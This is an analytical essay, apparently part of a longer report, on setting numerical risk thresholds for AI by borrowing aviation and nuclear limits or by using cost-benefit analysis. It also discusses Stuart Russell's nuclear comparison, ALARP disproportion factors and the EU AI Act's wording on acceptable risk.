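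The number comes from accident statistics and some division. European guidance on the design of large aeroplanes, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, starts from a historical record of about one serious accident per million hours of flight. About a tenth of these accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gives one in ten million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness supplies the last step. It assumes that a large aircraft has 100 different failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and shares the one in ten million equally among them:

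10⁻⁶ (serious accidents) × 1/10 (share due to systems) ÷ 100 (failure conditions) = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

These inputs are rough. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts with about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four in ten million, and the target became one in ten million because a target should improve on the past. The two accounts' starting rates differ by a factor of four, yet both arrive at the same round number, which suggests that the number was partly a choice.

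Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour applies to a single failure condition. All the systems together are allowed to cause one accident in ten million hours, which is a hundred times more, so people who quote one in a billion as the risk that aviation accepts greatly understate it. The calculation behind these limits started from an accident rate ten times higher again, at one per million hours. EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety agency, counts over 7.7 million flights by EU operators. If the average flight lasted two hours, the target for all systems would allow about 1.5 accidents a year, while the limit for a single failure condition would allow about one in 65 years.

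Aviation also has other targets, which are not fully consistent with one another. For mid-air collisions en route, the international target is five fatal accidents per billion flight-hours in each dimension (vertical, sideways and lengthwise). *Derivation of Safety Targets for NAV Application*, an air-navigation safety manual, describes "many gaps and inconsistencies" in the existing targets and derives new targets from accident data.

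Regulators still apply this limit to new kinds of aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA planned to apply one in a billion to electric air taxis that carry passengers over cities. If an air taxi had 300 ways of failing fatally, applying the same limit to each would allow three times as many accidents as in the original calculation.

### What nuclear regulators allow

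In Britain, a nuclear plant's annual risk of killing a given member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the risk must be reduced to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Koessler and colleagues trace this type of limit partly to a review by the UK's Health and Safety Executive of the risks people accept in common activities such as driving. Anyone who copies the British numbers for AI therefore also relies on an older judgement about what those activities show about acceptable risk.

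The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals relative to other risks of death. Reactor accidents may add at most 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near the plant already face, and a similar goal applies to cancer. If other accidents kill 1 in 2,000 people a year, the limit for reactor accidents is 1 in 2 million a year. Oddly, a relative limit like this loosens when other risks rise, for example if driving becomes more dangerous.

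Regulators also limit events inside the plant, because engineers can estimate those more easily than deaths outside it. The table of limits includes American and French examples from *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of four industries for the International Center for Future Generations.

| Regime | Limit | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour | one catastrophic failure condition |
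| UK nuclear, upper limit | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | death of a given member of the public |
| UK nuclear, lower limit | 1 in 1 million per plant-year | death of a given member of the public |
| US nuclear | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | damage to the reactor core |
| French nuclear | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | reactor failure |
| US nuclear | 1 in 1 million per reactor-year | large release of radioactivity |

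Core damage might not kill anyone if the containment building holds, so the core damage limit is a stand-in for risk, much like a capability threshold for AI. The limit is also less strict than it looks, because if 400 reactors all just met the American limit, there would be one case of core damage every 25 years on average.

Behrens and Özcan add that numerical limits matter less in Britain than in the United States. The British regulator judges each plant on its own "safety case", a document in which the operator lists the hazards and argues that it has met the ALARP test.

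### Why so many regulators say one in a million

Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators, including those for industrial safety, nuclear power and shipping, limit individual risk to one in a million per year. They suspect that regulators agree because most of them reviewed the limits already in force elsewhere and copied them.

If regulators copied the one-in-a-million figure from each other, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right. For example, if nine out of ten regulators copied the first, the figure reflects only one independent judgement.

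Regulators also use the same number for different purposes. In British nuclear regulation, one in a million is the level below which an operator can stop making improvements, and the maximum allowed risk is a hundred times higher. For American rocket launches, one in a million is the maximum for each launch. A government that announced "one in a million, as in other industries" for AI would still have to say which of these it meant.

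A limit for AI would also have to account for how many people are exposed. If each person's risk of death is capped at one in a million per year, a power station with 10,000 neighbours could cause one expected death per century, while an AI model that exposes everyone on Earth could cause 8,000 per year. Even a model with a one in a million chance per year of killing everybody would meet this limit.

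### Limits for accidents that kill a thousand people

Regulators' agreement does not extend to societal risk. Koessler and colleagues report a 2020 survey by Ehrhart and colleagues in which the yearly likelihood that regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

Britain's rules for transporting dangerous substances are at the loose end of the range. Under them, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and 1 in a million is acceptable. Switzerland's rules for fixed installations and tunnels are at the strict end, with the same two levels set at 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. Both Swiss limits are 100,000 times stricter than the British ones.

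Part of the gap could come from scope, since one tunnel needs a stricter limit than a country's entire traffic. But scope alone would explain the gap only if the British limit covered the equivalent of 100,000 Swiss installations. Switzerland is also not alone in setting such a strict limit, since the Dutch nuclear rule described earlier allows 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths, the same as the upper Swiss level. These governments probably just chose to accept different levels of risk.

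### Extending the line to a million deaths and to everyone

The worst outcomes people fear from AI are much larger than any these rules were written for. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman reports the computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimates of the death tolls, around 4,000 for the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and 20 million for COVID. An engineered pandemic would be closer in scale to COVID than to Chernobyl, and loss of control over AI might kill everyone.

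An analyst can get a limit for such events by extending an F/N line to the right, which requires a starting point and a slope. The Dutch rule divides the allowed frequency by the square of the number of deaths, so its slope is 2. Frank Farmer, a British nuclear regulator, proposed a slope close to 1, meaning an event with twice the consequences should be at most about half as frequent.

The table extends the upper British and Swiss limits in both ways. The formula is F = F₁₀₀₀ ÷ (N/1,000)ˢ, where F is the allowed yearly chance of N deaths, F₁₀₀₀ is the allowed yearly chance of 1,000 deaths and s is the slope.

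| Starting limit at 1,000 deaths | Slope | 1 million deaths | 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| British, 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 80 billion |
| British, 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Swiss, 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Swiss, 1 in 1 billion | 2 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 6 × 10²² |

For a million deaths, the strictest answer is 100 million times stricter than the loosest. For everyone, the factor is almost a trillion.

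The choice of country contributes a factor of 100,000 at any death toll. The slope used to extend the limit contributes a factor of 1,000 at a million deaths and 8 million at 8 billion deaths, so it matters more than the choice of country only above about 100 million deaths. British and Swiss officials chose their limits for lorries and tunnels, and had no reason to consider whether these would make sense for human extinction.

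Nobody could show that an activity meets the limits in the last column. Even the loosest, a yearly chance of 1 in 80 billion, means on average one catastrophe in nearly six times the age of the universe. The chance that the analyst has made a mistake is far larger than 1 in 80 billion. In practice, such a limit would ban any activity with a plausible route to extinction, unless someone could rule out that route on physical grounds, as physicists tried to do for colliders.

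Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* makes a related complaint about AI debates. When extinction is on one side of a risk calculation, almost any cost on the other side seems tolerable, even though the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. An F/N graph keeps severity and probability separate, because the number of deaths affects only the limit and the analyst has to estimate the probability independently. But with a slope of 2, the limit for extinction is so low that even a very sceptical estimate would exceed it, so the complaint partly applies to steep lines.

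### Stuart Russell's comparison with nuclear power

Russell, co-author of the standard university textbook on AI, has done much to popularise an AI risk limit based on the nuclear industry's. In Whitworth's interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI* (2025), he reasons that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

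Russell repeated the comparison at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reported him saying that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in ten million per year, whereas AI companies talk of a 10–20% risk of extinction and engineers privately put it at 60 or 70%. He said that AI was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

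The first step of Russell's argument is doubtful, because the nuclear limits that Behrens and Özcan list are far looser than his figure. The United States limits core damage to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and France limits reactor failure to 1 in 100,000. Russell may be thinking of a large release of radioactivity, or of what the best modern plants achieve, but even the American limit for large releases is ten times looser than his figure. If he had started from the American core damage limit, the same reasoning would have given an extinction limit between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

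The second step errs in the other direction. Russell makes the limit for extinction 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown. But extinction would kill about two million times as many people as he says Chernobyl did. If the limit fell only in proportion to the number of deaths, his meltdown figure would imply an extinction limit of 1 in 20 trillion. On an F/N graph, his numbers correspond to a slope of about 0.2 to 0.3, much flatter than any line drawn by the regulators mentioned here. His extinction limit is 80 to 800 times looser than the loosest entry for 8 billion deaths in the table above.

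A yearly limit can be compared only with a yearly estimate, and the percentages that executives give usually don't specify a period. Russell's claim that the risk exceeds his limit by a factor of 100,000 to a million would fit a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 1,000. The factor he gave in New Delhi implies a much higher risk. His practical conclusion holds with either factor, because even a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year would far exceed every limit discussed here. His limit, though, rests more on intuition than on nuclear practice.

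Russell has also reached a similar number from a different argument. In December 2025 testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reported in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that AI risk should be comparable to or lower than the background risk from asteroids. He thought people would accept something "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". This is a version of the asteroid test that physicists discussed for colliders, and Kent's reply that one danger does not justify adding another applies here too.

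Russell's other statements are less numerical and easier to defend. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", which is what an F/N line does. By September 2026, in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he was asking for a barrier that developers could cross only after showing that a system has the necessary safety properties, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines must.

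This approach borrows a procedure from other industries, but not a numerical risk limit. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, governments commonly define the acceptable risk and companies have to prove that they meet it. A company could follow the same procedure for AI, but someone would still have to tell it how low the risk must be and how much proof is enough.

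### Is AI too new for such numbers?

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought people from the nuclear and aviation industries together with AI companies and researchers to discuss thresholds. The OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* records an objection to copying limits such as one in a billion per flight-hour. The objection was that advanced AI is new, constantly changing and general-purpose, with little data on past incidents, so its risks are difficult to estimate. Others at the meeting replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

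The reply deals well with the lack of data. Aviation officials could count crashes before they set a target, and they still can. EASA reports three fatal accidents in Europe and 11 elsewhere in 2024. Nuclear engineers had no such record of meltdowns. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 built its estimates from two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safety system and works back to the parts that could have caused it. Engineers then use tests, past data and expert judgement to put a probability on each part, and combine the probabilities.

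The approach gained credibility after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that was hard to predict with older methods. So an industry can start using numerical limits before it has a long record of disasters.

But the reply does not address the objection that AI is general-purpose. A reactor has one purpose and a complete set of drawings, so engineers can list most of the ways it might fail and test a pump or a valve thousands of times. Developers of advanced AI have no such drawings. They "grow" a model, as Touzet and colleagues put it, by fitting billions or trillions of internal values to data, and nobody can fully explain how the result works. Users then apply the model to tasks its developers never considered. An aircraft's overall risk limit could be divided among an assumed 100 failure conditions, but nobody knows how many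 to assume for a general-purpose model.

Aviation's limit also rests on a design rule that ignores probability. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), its guidance on aircraft systems, tells engineers to assume that any single part fails during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and to make sure that the aircraft can still fly and land safely. Engineers use probability to assess combinations of failures. If two independent parts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion, well within the limit of one in a billion. A manufacturer can therefore claim to meet the limit without flying for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

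Touzet and colleagues found a similar mix of fixed requirements and probabilities in all five fields they compared: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. The US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight relies least on probabilities. It requires evidence from tests and measurements for certification, and does not accept probabilities because nobody can verify them.

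An AI regulator who copied only aviation's numerical limit would therefore miss half of the regime, arguably the more important half. A fuller copy would also require that no single failure, such as one bypassed safeguard, could lead to a catastrophe. A company can work towards that without knowing any probabilities. Touzet and colleagues think AI needs both kinds of rule, but they admit that today's models are too opaque to support strong guarantees. They call for research into systems that developers can prove are safe.

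### Hours, attackers and borders

A limit from another industry is set per unit of something, and AI has no obvious equivalent of the flight-hour. Suppose a regulator copied a limit of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per hour. If this meant each hour that a given model is in service, the limit would be about 1 in 114,000 per year. If it meant each hour that each copy of the model runs, and the company ran a million copies at once, the same limit would allow about nine catastrophes a year.

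Measuring risk per flight-hour suits aviation because passengers' exposure and, roughly, the distance they cover both grow with time in the air. An AI model's danger may depend much more on who uses it than on how long they use it. Ten million hours of homework help could carry less risk than one afternoon of use by a competent terrorist. A limit per model per year seems the least bad choice, but the regulator then also has to limit the number of models or add up their risks.

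Attackers cause a deeper problem because the aviation and nuclear calculations above deal with accidents, in which two independent safeguards rarely fail together. An attacker will try to defeat both at once, so the calculation that turned two modest failure rates into 1 in 10 billion no longer works. Even without an attacker, it could be wrong if the two safeguards were copies of the same AI model, because they would probably share weaknesses.

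Cybersecurity is the closest precedent here, but it offers little to copy. Touzet and colleagues describe a field with scarce data, where attackers adapt to each new defence and models based on past attacks quickly become obsolete. Its most widely used scoring system rates how severe a weakness is but largely leaves out how likely anyone is to exploit it. Russell's analogy has a related weakness, because a limit on accidental meltdowns is a poor guide to the risk from human misuse. He told AFP, in Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*, that he thinks this risk is higher over the next year or two than the risk from AI escaping control.

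The last mismatch is that industry limits apply within a particular territory, while people use AI models everywhere. The NRC's 1983 goals counted individuals within one mile of a plant and the wider population within 50 miles, as Koessler and colleagues note. A government could reasonably set such a limit for its own citizens. International nuclear standards mostly leave the choice of numbers to national authorities, according to Behrens and Özcan, which is why French and American limits can differ by a factor of ten. But a British AI company whose model just met the British limit for large accidents would expose Swiss citizens to 100,000 times the risk that their own government's limit allows. Countries could agree to apply the strictest limit among them or negotiate a common one, but either way they would be making a new choice rather than following precedent.

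### Old compromises and different benefits

Even if two industries matched perfectly, the older industry's limit could still be wrong. Regulators set the aviation target by starting from the existing accident rate and requiring an improvement. That is a reasonable way to run an industry, but the resulting target reflects what designers could achieve at the time and is weak evidence of what passengers ought to accept. If early jets had crashed ten times as often, the target would probably have been looser, and AI regulators might now be quoting one in 100 million.

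Some limits also exist because of a particular disaster. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several failures including that of the Teton Dam in 1976. They want AI to have rules before it has a disaster of its own, and copying existing limits is a quick way to get them. That speed is the best argument for copying. A regulator can adopt a number this year, defend it as no stricter than what other companies already have to meet, and revise it later.

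The greatest weakness of copying a limit from another industry is that it doesn't account for what people get in return for the risk. Suppose two AI models each add a 1 in a million chance per year of a disaster that kills a thousand people, but one writes advertisements and the other finds new medicines. A limit taken from the transport of chemicals would permit both or neither.

Regulators have sometimes tried to allow for this by choosing their precedent carefully. When the NRC set its goals, it compared nuclear power with coal, "the competing form of generating electricity". Both produce the same thing, so the benefits roughly cancel out and the comparison is mostly about harm. AI has no such competitor. Koessler and colleagues report that maritime regulators, who had a milder version of this problem, borrowed aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths instead of its limit. A regulator who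 did the same for AI would have to put a value on its benefits.

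## How does a cost-benefit analysis produce a threshold?

A cost-benefit analysis sets the limit at the level of risk where the expected harm from an activity balances what people gain from it. A limit copied from another industry does not take that gain into account.

In the simplest case, a company either releases a model or doesn't, and only one kind of disaster is possible. Call the yearly benefit of the release B, the harm if the disaster happens H, and the yearly chance that the release causes it p. The expected harm is p × H, so the release is worthwhile if

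B > p × H, or in other words p < B/H.

The limit on the yearly chance of disaster is therefore B/H, the yearly benefit divided by the harm the disaster would do. If a model brings $1 billion of benefit a year and the disaster would do $100 billion of harm, the limit is 1 in 100. Doubling the benefit would double the limit, and doubling the harm would halve it.

### Estimating B, p and H for one model

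B is what society gains from the release, compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose ten million people use the model, and each would pay $100 a year on top of its price rather than go back to the next best product. That comes to $1 billion a year. The analyst would add the company's profit and any gains to people who never use the model, such as patients who get a medicine it helped to discover. If a rival already sells a model that is nearly as good, B is small even if the new model has many users. If the alternative is to release the model six months later with better safeguards, B is only the gain from six months of use.

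The chance p is a marginal risk, which the analyst takes from a risk model or an expert panel. It must cover the same period as B and use the same baseline. Otherwise, a company could measure its benefits against a world without AI and its risks against a world full of rival models, which would make B look large and p look small.

H includes deaths, injuries, damage and lost output. Most releases carry more than one danger, so the benefit has to exceed the expected harm from all of them together. A regulator who allowed a probability of B/H for each of five dangers could accept total expected harm of five times the benefit.

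### The value of a statistical life

To add deaths to damage, the analyst must put a monetary value on each death. Analysts usually use the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their chance of dying, scaled up to one death avoided. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $132 to reduce their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one death on average, so that is the value of a statistical life in this group.

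Economists estimate the dollar value of preventing a death mainly from wages and surveys. If a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death pays $1,320 more a year than a similar safe job, 10,000 workers receive a total of $13.2 million for one expected death. The wage method uses revealed preferences, so a cost-benefit threshold often depends partly on them too. But workers may not know how dangerous their job is, and it is hard to separate extra pay for danger from extra pay for dirt or night shifts. In surveys, economists ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, but the answers can change with the order of the questions.

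The US government has no single official value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation used $13.2 million in 2023, up from $9.2 million in 2014, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency used $7.5 million in 2020.

These figures apply only to small changes in risk, and none of them is the price of a particular person's life. Someone who accepts $1,320 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not accept $6.6 million for a 1 in 2 risk, although the ratio of money to risk is the same. The figures also don't show whether a thousand deaths in one attack are worse than a thousand separate deaths.

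The value of a statistical life also rises with income, which is a problem when people use a product worldwide. One estimate for male factory workers in Ahmedabad, India, was about $0.64 million in 2018. An analyst who used local values would count an American death about twenty times as heavily as one in Ahmedabad. A regulator can avoid this by using one value for everybody, but that is a moral decision that can't be derived from wage studies.

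With $13.2 million per death and a model that brings $1 billion of benefit a year, the rule gives these limits, counting deaths alone:

| Deaths in the disaster | Harm (H) | Limit on the yearly chance (B/H) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $13.2 billion | about 1 in 13 |
| 10,000 | $132 billion | about 1 in 130 |
| 100,000 | $1.32 trillion | about 1 in 1,300 |
| 1 million | $13.2 trillion | about 1 in 13,000 |

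On an F/N graph this is a line with a slope of 1, and its height depends on the benefit. The limits are very loose. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, Britain's upper limit for transporting dangerous substances is 1 in 10,000 a year, about 760 times stricter than the cost-benefit limit. A cost-benefit analysis would produce Britain's limit only for an activity worth about $1.3 million a year, and transporting dangerous substances in Britain is surely worth far more.

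This is partly because breaking even is an undemanding standard. The rule compares releasing the model with not releasing it and leaves out the options in between, so a company could pass without taking inexpensive measures that would remove most of the risk.

### A safeguard that costs more than it gains

A better analysis therefore compares the cost of each safeguard with the damage it would prevent. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $20 million a year would cut the chance to 4 in 10,000. Expected damage would fall from $10 million a year to $4 million, a saving of $6 million. The safeguard costs over three times that much, so it fails a plain cost-benefit test.

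It can still pass the "gross disproportion" test that British regulators use to decide whether a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary by an association of pipeline operators, the test allows an operator to reject a safeguard only if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". Here the ratio is 20 ÷ 6, or about 3.3.

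The result depends on the factor. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested factors at the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, and its nuclear inspectors used them as a starting point. The table below applies them to the cyberattack safeguard.

| Test | Most a company must spend for a $6 million gain | Must it buy the $20 million safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cost-benefit test | $6 million | no |
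| Factor of 2 (low risks to the public) | $12 million | no |
| Factor of 3 (the most for risks to workers) | $18 million | no |
| Factor of 10 (high risks to the public) | $60 million | yes |

These are rules of thumb. HSE has no formula for when a disproportion becomes "gross", so this is judged case by case, though the factor should rise with the risk. HSE also wrote these rules with deaths and injuries in mind, so an AI regulator would have to decide which of them, if any, suits a cyberattack.

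The result also depends on how a company counts its costs. According to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, guidance on hazardous installations, an operator should subtract any money a safeguard saves it from what it spends on the safeguard. If the safeguard also saved the AI company $5 million a year in fraud, its net cost would be $15 million and the ratio would be 2.5, so a factor of 3 would be enough to require it. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, counts time and trouble as well as money, but ignores whether the operator can afford the measure. Under that approach, a start-up could not use its lack of money to justify running a dangerous model with weaker safeguards than a large company.

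Safeguards can also make a product less useful. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) gives the example of speed limits, which prevent accidents but make cars less useful, so nobody sets them at 5 km per hour. A filter that stops a model from answering questions about dangerous viruses will also turn away some vaccine researchers, and their lost work is part of the filter's cost.

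The threshold is the risk that remains when no further safeguard passes the test. Suppose the company's only other option is a second safeguard, which costs $50 million a year and would halve the remaining risk from 4 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Its cost would be 25 times its $2 million benefit, so the company wouldn't have to buy it even with a factor of 10. The accepted risk is then 4 in 10,000 a year. Under the plain test, the company would have bought neither safeguard, and the accepted risk would be 1 in 1,000. Both figures would change if safeguards became cheaper, so a regulator who fixed either as a limit would have to revisit it often.

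### Borrowing a ratio from airlines

According to Koessler and colleagues, maritime regulators found a way to count benefits without using a value of a statistical life. The regulators worked out how much benefit to society should outweigh the risk of one death. They took this ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and applied it to ships. Their measure of aviation's benefit was the revenue of aviation companies.

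Suppose, using invented numbers, that airlines earn $800 billion a year and 400 people a year die in crashes, or one death for every $2 billion of revenue. At that rate, a class of ships that earns $10 billion a year would be allowed to cause an average of five deaths a year, and an AI model that earns $20 billion a year would be allowed ten. If the model's only risk were an attack that kills 1,000 people, the threshold would be a 1 in 100 chance of that attack each year.

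With these numbers, the ratio requires about 150 times as much benefit per death as the $13.2 million used above. Revenue per death is this high because flying is so safe. The ratio therefore reflects how safe engineers have made aircraft, and nobody has shown that the benefits of flying balance the deaths at that ratio.

Revenue understates benefit even for airlines, because many passengers would have paid more than they did. If it understates the benefits of ships to a similar degree, the error largely cancels out. There is no reason to expect this for AI. Koessler and colleagues point out that many of its benefits to society, such as fundamental scientific advances, may never show up in a company's revenue. A model that a company gives away has no sales, so its threshold under the ratio would be zero deaths, however useful it is.

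Revenue can also overstate the benefit. Some of it comes from customers who switched from a rival, and some may come from fraudsters. A company could also increase the number of deaths it is allowed to cause by raising its prices, if enough customers kept paying.

### Three trade-offs

Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs that anyone setting a threshold by cost-benefit analysis has to settle: how to weigh harm against benefit, how much the cost of precautions should count, and how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a real danger.

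Weighing harm against benefit is the general form of the B/H rule, and greater benefits justify a looser limit. Under official guidance, benefits are often irrelevant once a risk exceeds the upper limit. Koessler and colleagues read this as an instruction for applying an existing limit. Whoever sets the limit should always consider the benefits. The hard part is finding a common scale for things as different as a scientific discovery and a wave of disinformation.

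A regulator can either loosen the risk limit where precautions are expensive, or keep a fixed upper limit and consider cost only for risks below it, as under ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). The fixed limit protects people better from an industry that claims every safeguard is unaffordable.

Errors in estimating risk can block a model that was safe enough to release (a false alarm) or let through one that was not (a miss). The earlier model has a benefit of $1 billion, a possible harm of $100 billion and a limit of 1 in 100. If testers estimate its risk at 1 in 200, it seems to pass easily. But if their estimates are always wrong by a factor of ten, and are as likely to be too high as too low, the true risk is either 1 in 2,000 or 1 in 20, which averages about 1 in 40. The expected harm is then about $2.5 billion, which is more than the benefit, so the release is not worthwhile.

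To allow for such errors, the regulator would have to reject any model whose estimated risk is above about 1 in 500. This margin is needed even if the regulator has no special aversion to disasters, because underestimating the risk by a factor of ten does far more damage than overestimating it. The extra margin that Koessler and colleagues want for irreversible harms would be added to this one.

### What speaks for the method

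The method's main advantage is that others can see and dispute each assumption. Critics have little to dispute if a company says only that its model's risk is acceptable, but if it estimates the benefit B at $1 billion and the harm H at $100 billion, a critic can reply that B is too high because half the users would have been just as happy with a rival product.

It also makes decisions more consistent. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends that departments use evidence-based values for preventing a death more, so that they do more about some risks and less about others where the benefits don't justify the cost. If one department spends $100 million to prevent one death while another turns down measures that would each prevent one for $5 million, moving the money to the second department would prevent 19 more deaths.

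And it counts benefits, which the people who would gain from a new medicine have every reason to want.

The philosopher Shrader-Frechette (2005), in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, adds that critics rarely offer a better alternative. Some argue that good decisions depend on intuition and experience, which no formula can capture. She replies that this may be true of driving a car, but a society has to combine millions of opinions, and the critics don't say whose intuition to follow when people disagree. Her argument is less convincing for AI thresholds, where expert judgement, precedent and revealed preferences are available as alternatives. But each of those also involves a trade-off between risk and benefit, usually an unstated one.

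### What speaks against it

The most serious objection is that a cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a large gain to some people can outweigh the deaths of others. Suppose the $1 billion model also helps to develop a medicine that saves 500 lives a year. At $13.2 million per life, B rises to $7.6 billion, and the rule would allow a 58% yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The calculation treats the patients and the victims as interchangeable, although the victims never agreed to the exchange. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, which is one reason, as Shrader-Frechette notes, that the poor often end up living with the most pollution.

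She replies that analysts can give more weight to an unfairly distributed risk than to a fairly distributed one, or give priority to the people who are worst off. If harm to bystanders counted three times as much as gains to users, H would triple and the limit would fall to a third of its original value. This answers the objection in principle, but no market or survey supplies the right weight, so someone has to choose it.

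Other critics say that some things have no price. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argues that people have a right not to be given cancer, which no benefit to others can override. Shrader-Frechette answers that an analyst can rule out any option that violates a right before calculating, or give the violation an infinitely negative value. The infinite value works poorly for AI, because dividing the benefit B by infinity gives a limit of zero, which would forbid any model with any chance of violating the right. Ruling out options in advance works better, and an upper limit on individual risk similarly protects each person before anyone counts benefits.

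Many harms from AI are difficult to price, even for people who have no moral objection to doing so. Ziosi and colleagues conclude that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, to effects on public goods, and to harms that nobody can quantify. If people stop trusting what they read, for example, the loss is real, but an analyst who can't put a figure on it will probably leave it out, which in effect values it at zero.

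Even when figures are available, the result can look more precise than it is. If B might be anywhere from $500 million to $5 billion, and H anywhere from $10 billion to $1 trillion, the limit could be anywhere from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 2. Shrader-Frechette agrees that analysts often claim too much objectivity, but blames the people who use the method rather than the method itself. An honest analyst would publish the whole range. A wide range doesn't matter if every value in it supports the same decision. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the first two decades of the Clean Air Act, it estimated benefits of $5.6 trillion to $49.4 trillion and costs of $523 billion, so even the lowest estimate of the benefits was more than ten times the cost. A decision about an AI model is unlikely to be so clear, since the range for H alone could easily reverse it.

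Finally, the company that wants to release the model may do the analysis itself. It knows the most about B, has the strongest motive to exaggerate it, and can choose the most favourable value for every uncertain number. Shrader-Frechette proposes that groups with different ethical assumptions carry out rival analyses, which she says Ann Arbor and Cambridge in the United States have done successfully. For AI, a regulator could commission a second analysis and make the company explain the differences. This would work only if the regulator had access to the company's data.

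### The argument over "reasonable" risk reduction in the EU's AI Act

European lawmakers had a version of this debate when they wrote the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect access to jobs, education or public services. The European Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, and made no allowance for cost. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed softer wording. The remaining risk would have to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", and providers would weigh safety measures against a system's potential benefits.

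The choice would determine which of the two safeguards against a cyberattack the company must buy. If it had to reduce risk as far as possible, it would need to buy both the $20 million safeguard and the $50 million one. Under a plain comparison of costs and benefits, it could refuse both. Under ALARP with a factor of 10, it would have to buy only the cheaper one.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino sided with the Parliament. They argued that a company can always add one more safeguard, so a duty to reduce risk "as far as possible" has no clear stopping point. They pointed to medical devices, where the Commission had insisted on reducing risk "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where the reduction should end. The strict rule also led companies to hide their cost-benefit reasoning, and some consultants advised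 manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledge that there is also a good case for the strict wording. It makes clear to careless companies that the regulator is serious, whereas under a reasonableness test, engineers with a commercial interest have to make value judgements that even courts find difficult. They reply that somebody makes those judgements under the strict wording too, because in practice "as far as possible" comes to mean the "state of the art", which technical standards bodies and large technology companies set. They would rather have regulators and affected groups help to decide what is reasonable. They also suggest ALARP as a compromise, because its bias towards safety leaves companies less room to resolve doubts in their own favour. ALARP seems the best of the three options, provided the regulator publishes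 the disproportion factor.

The final Act was a compromise between the two sides. It dropped "as far as possible" and required providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". But it left out the Parliament's word "reasonably" before "judged" and the explicit weighing of safety measures against benefits.

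Legal scholars disagree about what this means. Some believe the change lets a provider leave out a safeguard that costs more than it gains, since the Act also aims to support innovation. It is more doubtful whether a provider may accept a higher remaining risk because its system is especially useful. That would allow more risk from AI in a medical device than from AI in a pleasure boat, but the Act's rules for high-risk systems hardly mention usefulness. Technical standards are unlikely to settle the matter because they cover general procedures, not particular uses. Each provider will probably have to choose its own limit and defend it to a regulator or a court, perhaps after the harm has happened.

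## Does cost-benefit analysis still work when the loss could be everyone?

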